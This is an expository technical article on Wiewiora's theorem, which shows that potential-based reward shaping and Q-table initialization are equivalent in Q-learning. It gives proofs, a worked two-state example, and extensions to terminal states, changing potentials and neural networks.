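# Wiewiora's theorem: potential-based reward shaping and Q-value initialization are equivalent

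## Q-learning, shaping rewards and the 1999 invariance result

Wiewiora's theorem concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It compares two ways of giving a hint to an agent that uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action looks in each situation. The designer can either give the agent extra rewards of a certain form (potential-based shaping) or write the same hint into the table before learning starts. Eric Wiewiora proved in a 2003 research note, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that the two agents make exactly the same changes to their tables from the same experience, and that they also behave alike as long as they choose actions only by the differences between the entries.

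The note builds on a 1999 theorem about which extra rewards a designer can safely add. Both results need some vocabulary.

### Tasks, Q-values and the Q-learning update

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in each next state s' after taking action a in state s), a reward function R(s,a,s') and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. With discounting, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for only γᵗ of its face value, so a run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … has the return

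R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

At a discount rate of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A discount rate below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end, provided the rewards are bounded.

A Q-value is an estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. Its true value under optimal behaviour is Q*(s,a), and this satisfies the Bellman equation:

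Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max_b Q*(s',b) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s'. An agent that knew Q* could take the highest-valued action in every state. But an agent normally doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance, so it can't solve the equation directly.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, works from samples instead. Each step gives the agent one experience: a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s'. The agent then changes a single entry of its table:

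Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s',b) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the target computed from the latest step minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, the error is 2.6, and the entry moves to 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3.

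In a finite MDP, the table converges to Q* from any initial values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The initial values still affect the early updates, and through them the agent's behavior, because the targets are computed partly from the table. In the example, the discounted entry of 4 contributed 3.6 of the target's 4.6.

The agent also needs a rule for turning Q-values into actions. The greedy rule takes the action with the largest Q-value, which is fine once the table is accurate but can lock the agent out of actions it has underrated. The ε-greedy rule takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Under the softmax rule (also known as Boltzmann exploration) the probability of action a is

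exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favours the higher values. Adding the same number c to every Q-value in a state makes no difference to any of these rules: the largest entry is still the largest, and in the softmax formula the factor exp(c/τ) cancels.

### Why designers add rewards, and how it goes wrong

In many tasks, rewards are rare. If the only reward is at a distant goal and the Q-table starts at zero, the agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore add a shaping reward F(s,a,s') for signs of progress. They train the agent on R + F but still judge it by R alone. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (Mahajan, 2025) trace the idea to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 taught animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler acts.

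The standard example of a shaping reward that produced unwanted behaviour comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, to train an agent first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

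Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a small example without discounting. Four states lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step forward or back along the row has a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal has a reward of 100, so going straight to the goal from the far end earns 97. Stepping forward and then back earns −2. If every forward step along the row gets a bonus of 3, the direct route earns 106, but stepping forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can therefore keep increasing its total reward by repeating those two steps, and it does best by never reaching the goal.

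The fix is to take the bonus away when the agent steps back. The four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and the shaping reward is the change in potential. Steps forward along the row still earn the extra 3, steps back lose 3, and the last step into the goal carries no bonus. The straight ride earns 106 as before. A ride with one detour earns 104, compared with 95 without shaping. Shaping adds exactly 9 to every ride from the far end to the goal, however much it wanders, so the detour again lowers the total by 2.

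### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Let Φ be a potential function, meaning any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition. The first half of the theorem concerns sufficiency: with shaping of this form, the optimal policies of the shaped MDP are exactly those of the original, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever R. Nothing in the theorem requires Φ to be a good guide. A potential that points away from the goal is just as safe in this sense.

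The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three steps the discounted shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same power of γ, so it cancels. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where γⁿΦ(sₙ) is the boundary term. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the boundary term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). For example, with γ = 0.9 and potentials no larger than 100 in size, it is under 0.003 after a hundred steps. Tasks that stop after finitely many steps keep the boundary term, and the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at terminal states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the parallel with physics that the word "potential" suggests. In a conservative force field, the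 energy needed to get from one point to another depends only on the two points.

Without discounting, a loop earns no net shaping reward, but with discounting, a loop of n steps from s back to s collects (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single transitions around a cycle can also carry positive shaping rewards. The agent still can't gain by looping, because every way of continuing from s eventually collects the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s).

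The total shaping reward is the same along every trajectory from s₀, so its average is the same for every policy. If V(π,s) is the expected return of policy π from state s, shaping changes it to V(π,s) − Φ(s) for every π. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats Φ as a credit assigned to each state, which any policy starting there loses. If the start state is random, the loss is the average of Φ over start states, which is also the same for every policy.

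Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by expected discounted reward. This is a stronger result than preserving the optimal policies, because two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently. With shaping, the second-best policy stays second-best and trails the best by the same margin. Klassen concludes that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original one. This matters because training usually stops short of the optimum.

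The true Q-values shift in the same way, and the Bellman equation shows it directly. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q*(s',b) − Φ(s')) ]

Φ(s') is the same for every action b, so it can move inside the maximum. The resulting equation shows that Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped MDP. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the shaped task's optimal Q-values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Within each state, the Q-values of all actions shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

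### What the necessity half claims

*Robusta* (2021) restates the converse for fixed states, actions and γ. If no potential function produces the shaping reward F, then there exist a transition function and a reward function for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. So no other additive form is safe for every possible transition model, but a designer who knows the transition model may have other safe choices. Bahrpeyma warns against taking the theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

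A small construction shows why the converse holds. Suppose γ < 1 and F depends only on the current and next states. Let z be a state where the agent can stay forever, and assume F is zero for staying there. (This loses no generality, because a constant bonus c on every transition is potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1−γ), and can be subtracted.) If F is not potential-based, there must be states s and u for which the route s → u → z has a different discounted total of F than the direct route s → z. Otherwise Φ(s) = −F(s,z) would be a potential for F. Call the size of this difference Δ. We can then build an MDP in which the agent at s has only these two routes, and choose R so that the route with less shaping reward is better than the other by Δ/2 without F and worse by Δ/2 with it. If F instead differs between two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state, the same construction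 works with those two actions.

Doubling all the rewards amounts to adding F = R and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem fixes F first and then lets R vary. Ng and colleagues list positive rescaling separately, as a transformation already familiar from utility theory.

The original converse relies on complete freedom to choose the transition model. Jenner and colleagues later showed that it still holds when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that whenever a state has two different possible next states, the agent has different actions that can lead to them.

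The sufficiency half of the result predates the 1999 paper. Mahajan's notes credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method". Porteus's paper, *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, comes from operations research and uses the method to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. Mahajan's companion notes, *Inventory management*, add that Whittle used the same method on an inventory problem in 1982. Both Porteus and Whittle wanted to solve models that were already known. The 1999 paper applied the idea to agents that have to learn, and added the converse.

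### Before convergence

The invariance theorem does not address learning speed, which is what designers wanted from shaping. It describes the optimum and the ranking of policies, which are both properties of the MDP, and involves no learning algorithm. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states that policies learned with shaping converge to the same optimum as policies learned without it, but differ during learning.

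In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the optimal value of each state. They compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping. The reason to estimate the optimal value is that if Φ(s) equalled it for every state, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task would be zero, and the agent would have little left to learn. This argument, which the learning curves support, is about the values the agent converges to and doesn't establish what shaping does to the learner before then.

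Shaping shifts the optimal Q-values from Q* to Q* − Φ, which is a clue to its connection with initialization. If a shaped learner's table starts at zero and an unshaped learner's table starts at Φ, each entry in both tables must change by Q* − Φ to reach its optimal value. These equal differences alone don't guarantee that the two learners make the same updates.

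## The theorem, its proof and a worked example

Wiewiora compared two learners one experience at a time. The first, L, starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F on every step. The second, L', starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and never receives F. Q₀ can be any table and Φ any potential. Both learners use the same γ and the same learning rate α, which may vary over time if it varies identically for both.

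The reward r in an experience (s, a, r, s') is the environment's reward alone, and L adds F(s,s') to it when it computes its update. The two learners can therefore have the same experience even though they learn from different rewards.

Let ΔQ(s,a) be the total change in an entry of L's table since the start, and ΔQ'(s,a) the total change in the same entry of the table of L'. The current tables are then

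Q(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + ΔQ(s,a)

Q'(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ'(s,a)

### Theorem 1: the same updates

By Theorem 1, if L and L' learn from the same sequence of experiences, then ΔQ(s,a) = ΔQ'(s,a) for every state and action at every point in the sequence.

The proof is by induction on the number of experiences. Before the first one, neither table has changed, so ΔQ and ΔQ' are zero everywhere. Now suppose that ΔQ and ΔQ' agree everywhere after some number of experiences, and that the next experience is (s, a, r, s'). L's error is

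δ = r + F(s,s') + γ max_b Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)

Writing out F and Q gives

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b [Q₀(s',b) + ΔQ(s',b)] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

The error of L' has no shaping term, but its table contains the potentials:

δ' = r + γ max_b [Q₀(s',b) + Φ(s') + ΔQ'(s',b)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ'(s,a)

Two steps turn δ' into δ. First, ΔQ can replace ΔQ' in both places, because the induction assumes they are equal. (Wiewiora makes this substitution without comment. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, give it a line of its own when they repeat the proof.) Second, Φ(s') can leave the maximum, because it is the same number for every action b. Hence

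δ' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b [Q₀(s',b) + ΔQ(s',b)] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a) = δ

Both learners add α times this error to the same entry and change no others, so ΔQ and ΔQ' still agree. This completes the induction.

Initializing the Q-values once can match a shaping reward that arrives on every step because the potentials never drop out of the table of L'. Each error includes a discounted value at s' minus a value at s, so the offsets in those two entries always contribute γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward that L receives from outside. The γ in F therefore has to be the same as the γ in the learner's update, since otherwise the two contributions would differ.

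Equivalently, the theorem states that Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) after every experience. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), in which a language model writes measures of progress for simulated robot tasks, proves it in this form. The paper's label for the result, "Convergence Efficiency", is a bit misleading because the induction gives no rate of convergence. The proof is for Q-values stored in a table, so it doesn't cover the paper's experiments, which train neural networks.

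The theorem holds for any Q₀, so it also covers combining the two methods. If a designer initializes the table to Φ and also adds the shaping reward, the learner makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts at 2Φ, so the hint counts twice. A shaped learner whose table starts at −Φ makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts at zero, so the hint has no effect.

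### A worked example

The example task has two states, A and B, and a terminal state G. The agent has two actions in A and B. "On" moves it from A to B or from B to G, and "stay" leaves it where it is. Entering G earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. The example uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with potentials Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 8 and Φ(G) = 0.

L starts with every Q-value at 0. L' starts with 4 for both actions in A and 8 for both actions in B. Both learners then go through the same three experiences, choosing "on" each time: A to B, B to G, and, in a new episode, A to B again.

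| Experience | F | Error of L | Error of L' | New entry in L | New entry in L' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, r = 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 | 0 + 3.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = **3.2** | 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = **3.2** | Q(A,on) = 1.6 | Q'(A,on) = 5.6 |
| B → G, r = 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 10 − 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = **2** | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 8 = **2** | Q(B,on) = 1 | Q'(B,on) = 9 |
| A → B, r = 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 | 0 + 3.2 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.6 = **2.5** | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5.6 = **2.5** | Q(A,on) = 2.85 | Q'(A,on) = 6.85 |

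The entries for "on" in A end at 2.85 and 6.85, which are still 4 apart.

In the second row, L loses 8 of its 10 points as it reaches the goal. L' also learns only a little from this step, because its entry was already 8 and a reward of 10 is only 2 more than expected, so L's loss is not a penalty for success.

The third row is the first in which the maximum is taken over unequal values. In B, L has 1 for "on" and 0 for "stay", while L' has 9 and 8. For both, the maximum is the value of "on", and the two maxima differ by Φ(B) = 8. If the agent then stays in A, L receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 and has an error of −0.4 + 0.9 × 2.85 − 0 = 2.165. The error of L' is also 0.9 × 6.85 − 4 = 2.165.

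### Theorem 2: the same behaviour

Theorem 1 assumes that both agents have the same experiences. But a learning agent's experiences depend on its actions, so two agents with different Q-tables might soon act differently and have different experiences. Wiewiora's second theorem rules this out for advantage-based policies, a large class of policies in which the probability of choosing each action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in the current state.

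By Theorem 2, L and L' choose their next action with the same probabilities if they have learned from the same experiences and use the same advantage-based policy.

By Theorem 1, the two tables' values in state s differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, so the differences between action values are the same in both tables. The greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules are all advantage-based, and Wiewiora remarks that almost all policies in use are.

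Together, the two theorems cover the whole of learning. At the start, L and L' choose their first action with the same probabilities, and the environment responds to that action in the same way for both. If the first experience is the same, their tables change by the same amounts, so the probabilities for the second action are the same too, and so on. Every possible learning history is therefore equally likely for L and for L'. If the two runs also use the same random numbers, they match step for step. (This includes the random numbers that break ties. In the example, "on" and "stay" begin level in both tables.)

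A rule that isn't advantage-based breaks the match quickly. Take the tables after the first update in the example. In A, L has 1.6 for "on" and 0 for "stay", and L' has 5.6 and 4. Suppose the agents choose actions in proportion to their Q-values:

- L chooses "on" with probability 1.6 / (1.6 + 0) = 1.
- L' chooses "on" with probability 5.6 / (5.6 + 4) ≈ 0.58.

L never stays in A at this point, while L' stays about four times in ten. Under softmax with a temperature of 1, both choose "on" with a probability of about 0.83, because the two actions' values differ by 1.6 in each table. A rule that accepts any action with a value above 5 would also make L and L' behave differently, since L' has such an action in A and L has none.

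Theorem 1 is still true under such rules. If someone recorded the experiences of L' and fed them to L, the two tables would still change by the same amounts. But the two agents might not gather the same experiences when each chooses its own actions.

### What the shaped learner converges to

Because of the equivalence, convergence results for ordinary Q-learning also apply to the shaped learner. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives the exact condition on the learning rates: for each state and action, they must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets this condition. If the agent also keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to Q* with probability 1. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) formalized a proof of this convergence in Lean, a language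 in which a computer checks every step.

These conditions do not depend on the starting table, so the table of L' converges to Q*. L's table is always exactly Φ lower than that of L', so it converges to Q* − Φ. In the example, the limits are as follows.

| State and action | Limit for L' (Q*) | Limit for L (Q* − Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| A, on | 9 | 5 |
| A, stay | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| B, on | 10 | 2 |
| B, stay | 9 | 1 |

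The equivalence gives a second way to prove the invariance theorem. L is an ordinary Q-learner in the shaped task, so its table converges to that task's optimal Q-values. By the equivalence, the same table converges to Q* − Φ. The shaped task's optimal Q-values are therefore Q* − Φ, so the best actions in each state and the optimal policies are unchanged. This proof doesn't need the telescoping sum or the rearranged Bellman equation.

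This result is narrower than the one Ng and colleagues proved. It applies only to finite tasks with Q-values stored in a table, covers the optimal policies but not the ranking of the others, and does not address the converse.

The two learners are equally far from their optimal Q-values at every step, because Q − (Q* − Φ) = Q' − Q*. So any bound on how long ordinary Q-learning takes from a given starting table also applies to a shaped learner that starts from Q₀, with Q₀ + Φ as the starting table in the bound.

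### Other algorithms and several learners

Wiewiora proved the theorem only for Q-learning. He stated without a full proof that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods (methods that, like Q-learning, update one estimate partly from a later one), and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces.

The same argument works for Sarsa, whose target uses Q(s',a'), the value of the action a' that the agent takes next, instead of the maximum that Q-learning uses. That entry also includes the offset Φ(s') in the table of L', so the two errors are again equal. The experience now has to include a'. The argument also extends to eligibility traces, which record recently visited states and actions so that the agent can apply one error to many entries at once. If both learners have the same errors and the same traces, they make the same changes to their tables.

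What the proof needs from the maximum is only that it rises by c when every entry rises by c. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, used this property to prove the equivalence for soft Q-learning with tables. Soft Q-learning rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, and at a temperature of 1 it replaces the maximum with

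log Σ_b exp(Q(s',b))

Adding Φ(s') to every Q-value multiplies the sum by exp(Φ(s')), and the logarithm turns this factor back into an added Φ(s'). The rest of the induction is unchanged.

Devlin and Kudenko extended both theorems to several Q-learners that share an environment. Each agent has its own Q-table and treats the others as part of the environment. An experience now consists of the state, every agent's action and reward, and the next state, and the induction works for each agent separately. Replacing a shaped agent with an initialized one therefore doesn't affect the others.

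They also proved that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. But a task can have several equilibria, and in their experiments shaping changed which one the agents reached by changing how the agents explored. Since shaping is equivalent to Q-value initialization, the initial Q-values can also change which equilibrium the agents reach.

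### Initialize instead of shaping

Wiewiora concluded that in an environment with discrete states, the designer should initialize the Q-table with the potential and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In the example, this means setting two entries to 4 and two to 8 before the first episode. Shaping gives the same result but requires an extra calculation on every step and creates more chances for mistakes, such as using the wrong γ.

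The advice assumes an advantage-based policy and a Q-table that the designer can initialize. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful in continuous state spaces and left that case for later research.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential over states can mark B as better than A, but it can't recommend "on" over "stay" directly. The agent has to discover by trying that "on" leads to B. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials Φ(s,a) that depend on the action as well. Their look-ahead advice adds

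F(s,a,s',a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

where a' is the action whose value the learner uses in its target. Let L start at Q₀ and receive this reward, and let L' start at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,a) without it. L's error is

r + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Grouping each Q-value with its potential gives

r + γ[Q(s',a') + Φ(s',a')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a)]

This is the error of L', so the updates still match as long as both learners use the same a'. In Sarsa, a' is the next action taken. In Q-learning, L' uses the action with the largest entry in its own table, so L must use the action with the largest Q + Φ. We can no longer take the potential outside the maximum, because Φ(s',b) varies with b.

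The agent's choice of actions also needs a correction. The two tables now differ by Φ(s,a), which depends on the action, so the gaps between the Q-values of different actions in a state are no longer the same in both tables. To behave like L', L must choose actions by Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Without this correction, good advice can make the agent choose the wrong action. Suppose the designer recommends "on" in A by setting Φ(A,on) = 4 and Φ(A,stay) = 0. After convergence, L's entries in A are 9 − 4 = 5 for "on" and 8.1 − 0 = 8.1 for "stay". An agent that chose greedily by Q alone would stay in A forever, because the advice lowered the entry for "on". Adding the potentials back gives 9 and 8.1, so the agent chooses "on". Bahrpeyma writes that such advice must modify action selection rather than the reward, but look-ahead advice modifies both.

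In the same 2003 paper, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan also proposed look-back advice, which compares the current state and action with the previous pair: F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s_prev,a_prev)/γ. From any step onwards, these rewards add up to −Φ(s_prev,a_prev)/γ, which the agent can no longer influence, so in principle it can choose actions by Q alone. However, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues point out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the 2003 paper develops the theory only for look-ahead advice.

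Harutyunyan and colleagues built a method on look-ahead advice but got the correction to action selection wrong. They wanted to let an expert supply any reward function and have the agent learn a matching potential Φ(s,a) along the way. They argued that the agent only had to add the potential's initial values to Q when choosing actions, so if these were zero, it could choose by Q alone.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. The discounted shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to the value of −Φ(s,a) at time t, which is generally no longer zero. The original paper already proves that, once the potential has converged, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, so an agent that chooses by Q alone then maximizes the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which potential-based shaping was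 meant to avoid. Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction, but with it, good advice no longer made the agent learn faster.

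## Where the equivalence fails, and what it implies for learning speed

The proof assumes that the Q-value table of L' contains the same potentials that L receives through its shaping rewards. This assumption may fail at the end of an episode, when the reward scheme changes, or when a neural network replaces the table.

### Terminal states and time limits

Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero because no action follows it, so the designer can't add a potential there when initializing L'. The two learners therefore match only if Φ(G) is also zero for L. If the designer sets Φ(G) = 5 in the example, L's shaping reward on the first step from B to G is 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5, and its error is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. The error of L' is still 10 − 8 = 2, because its table doesn't include Φ(G).

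The same mistake can change which policy is optimal. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) describes an agent that chooses between two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the current state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent does best by choosing the first state. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero, but the 2017 paper explains that this isn't enough, because the total shaping reward would then include the discounted potential of the last state before the terminal one, which the agent can also influence.

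Many experiments also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ's rule is that the state where a run stops must have zero potential in that run, even if it keeps its ordinary potential in others. For the equivalence, the right choice depends on how the learners treat the last step. Suppose a time limit stops the example at B, after the agent's first step:

- If the learners treat this as the end of the episode, their targets include no value for B. The error of L' is 0 − 4 = −4, and L has the same error only if Φ(B) counts as zero on this step.
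- If they treat it as an interruption, their targets include the estimated value of B as usual. The error of L' is 3.2, and L needs the ordinary Φ(B) = 8 to match it.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko covered this case in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). They proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the shaping reward is

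F = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s)

where Φ_t is the potential at step t. The intermediate terms then cancel as they do with a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma adds a qualification. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored data, the result applies only to an enlarged process whose states include those quantities. It doesn't follow that the optimal policies of the original task are safe.

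A changing potential can preserve the optimal policies, but no choice of initial Q-values reproduces its effect on learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes this point, citing the 2012 paper. In the example, suppose a time limit interrupts the first episode at B, and the second episode begins with the same step from A to B. An unshaped learner's values in B haven't changed, so it has the same target both times. With α = 0.5, its second error is half its first, whatever table it started from. L's errors under the original potential also halve, from 3.2 to 1.6. But if the designer raises Φ(B) from 8 to 10 between the two steps, L's second shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and its second error is 5 − 1.6 = 3.4, which no starting table can produce in an unshaped learner whose first error was 3.2.

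The designer could restore the match by subtracting the change in potential from L's table at the same moment. Lowering both of L's entries in B by 2 brings the second error back to 5 − 0.9 × 2 − 1.6 = 1.6.

Changing potentials cause a further problem for agents that store experiences and learn from them repeatedly, as most deep Q-learners do. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. If the program updates only the next state's potential, the shaping terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both potentials with the current Φ, the result is ordinary shaping again, but the shaped task changes whenever Φ does.

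In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) recompute both. In their simulated robot tasks, a vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a network trained on its preferences supplies the potential. Recomputing the rewards doesn't adjust the agent's existing value estimates, so they are off by the change in potential until further training corrects them.

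### Neural networks

Wiewiora's advice to initialize instead of shaping is harder to follow in large tasks, where a neural network usually computes the Q-values. A designer could train the network to output Φ(s) for every action and then let it learn without shaping. But each update changes weights that affect many states. Müller and Kudenko point out in the 2025 paper that the values of unvisited states may therefore change before the agent reaches them.

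The values in a shaped network drift too, but differently. In most networks, the effect of an update depends on the current weights, and the two networks start with different weights. Even if their first errors are equal, their later ones generally aren't. The equivalence does hold when Q-values are weighted sums of fixed features and some choice of weights produces exactly Φ. Adding those weights to the initial weights is then equivalent to shaping, because the effect of an update on such Q-values doesn't depend on the current weights.

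For any other network, the designer can get an exact match by adding the potential to the output and leaving the initial weights alone. Let f_w(s,a) be the output of a network with weights w. L uses Q = f_w and receives shaping rewards. L' receives none and uses

Q'(s,a) = f_w(s,a) + Φ(s)

where training never changes Φ. Both start with the same weights. As in the proof of Theorem 1, Φ(s') can leave the maximum, so both learners have the same error δ. The usual temporal-difference update then changes the weights by

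w ← w + α δ ∇f_w(s,a)

where the gradient ∇f_w(s,a) measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Since Φ contains no trainable weights, the gradient is the same for both learners, and so are their new weights. By induction, their weights stay equal after every experience, and the two agents behave alike under any advantage-based policy.

Wiewiora left open the case of an agent with a restricted representation of the state. He suggested that shaping might help such an agent, because any function of the state can serve as the potential. The fixed term has the same advantage, but initial weights are limited to functions that the network can represent.

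### Starting values that are too low or too high

Where the equivalence holds, a shaped learner that starts from Q₀ learns exactly as fast as an unshaped learner that starts from Q₀ + Φ. A potential can therefore slow learning in the same ways as bad starting values.

Wiewiora drew this warning from a 1996 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the Q-values start below their optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time.

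Suppose ordinary steps earn 0, γ is 0.95 and every Q-value starts at 1. The first action the agent tries has a target of 0.95, so its Q-value falls and a greedy agent tries a different action the next time it is in that state. If every Q-value starts at −1, the target is −0.95, so the Q-value rises and the agent repeats the action whether or not it leads anywhere useful.

More generally, the first update raises an entry if the reward, including shaping, is above (1 − γ)Q_init, where Q_init is the common starting value. Müller and Kudenko argue that a good potential should put the shaped reward above this threshold for steps towards higher potential and below it for other steps. Even the optimal state values can fail as a potential if the starting Q-values are wrong. On a 25-by-25 grid with this potential, learners whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 didn't converge within 100,000 steps. A learner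 that started at 0 converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, because actions it hadn't tried were still tied with the best ones.

Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant at every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

Adding b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r to the shaping reward of every step that doesn't end the episode removes Q_init and r from the threshold. Here Q_init is the initial Q-value and r is the ordinary step reward.

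They tested the shift with tabular Q-learning on a square grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The potential increased with closeness to the goal, so it guided the agent perfectly. They used γ = 0.95, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and five runs per setting. When reaching the goal earned 1 and other steps earned 0, only the matching shifts (−0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively) led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

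By Wiewiora's theorem, the three successful settings are all the same learner. A shaped learner with starting value Q_init and potential Φ_b makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts at

Q_init + Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ) = Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ)

Q_init cancels out. Since r is 0 in this version of the task, every matched run is equivalent to an unshaped run that starts at Φ, apart from random variation. A mismatched run is equivalent to one whose starting values are all too high or too low by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows how much the level of the starting values matters, and a designer using a table can set that level directly.

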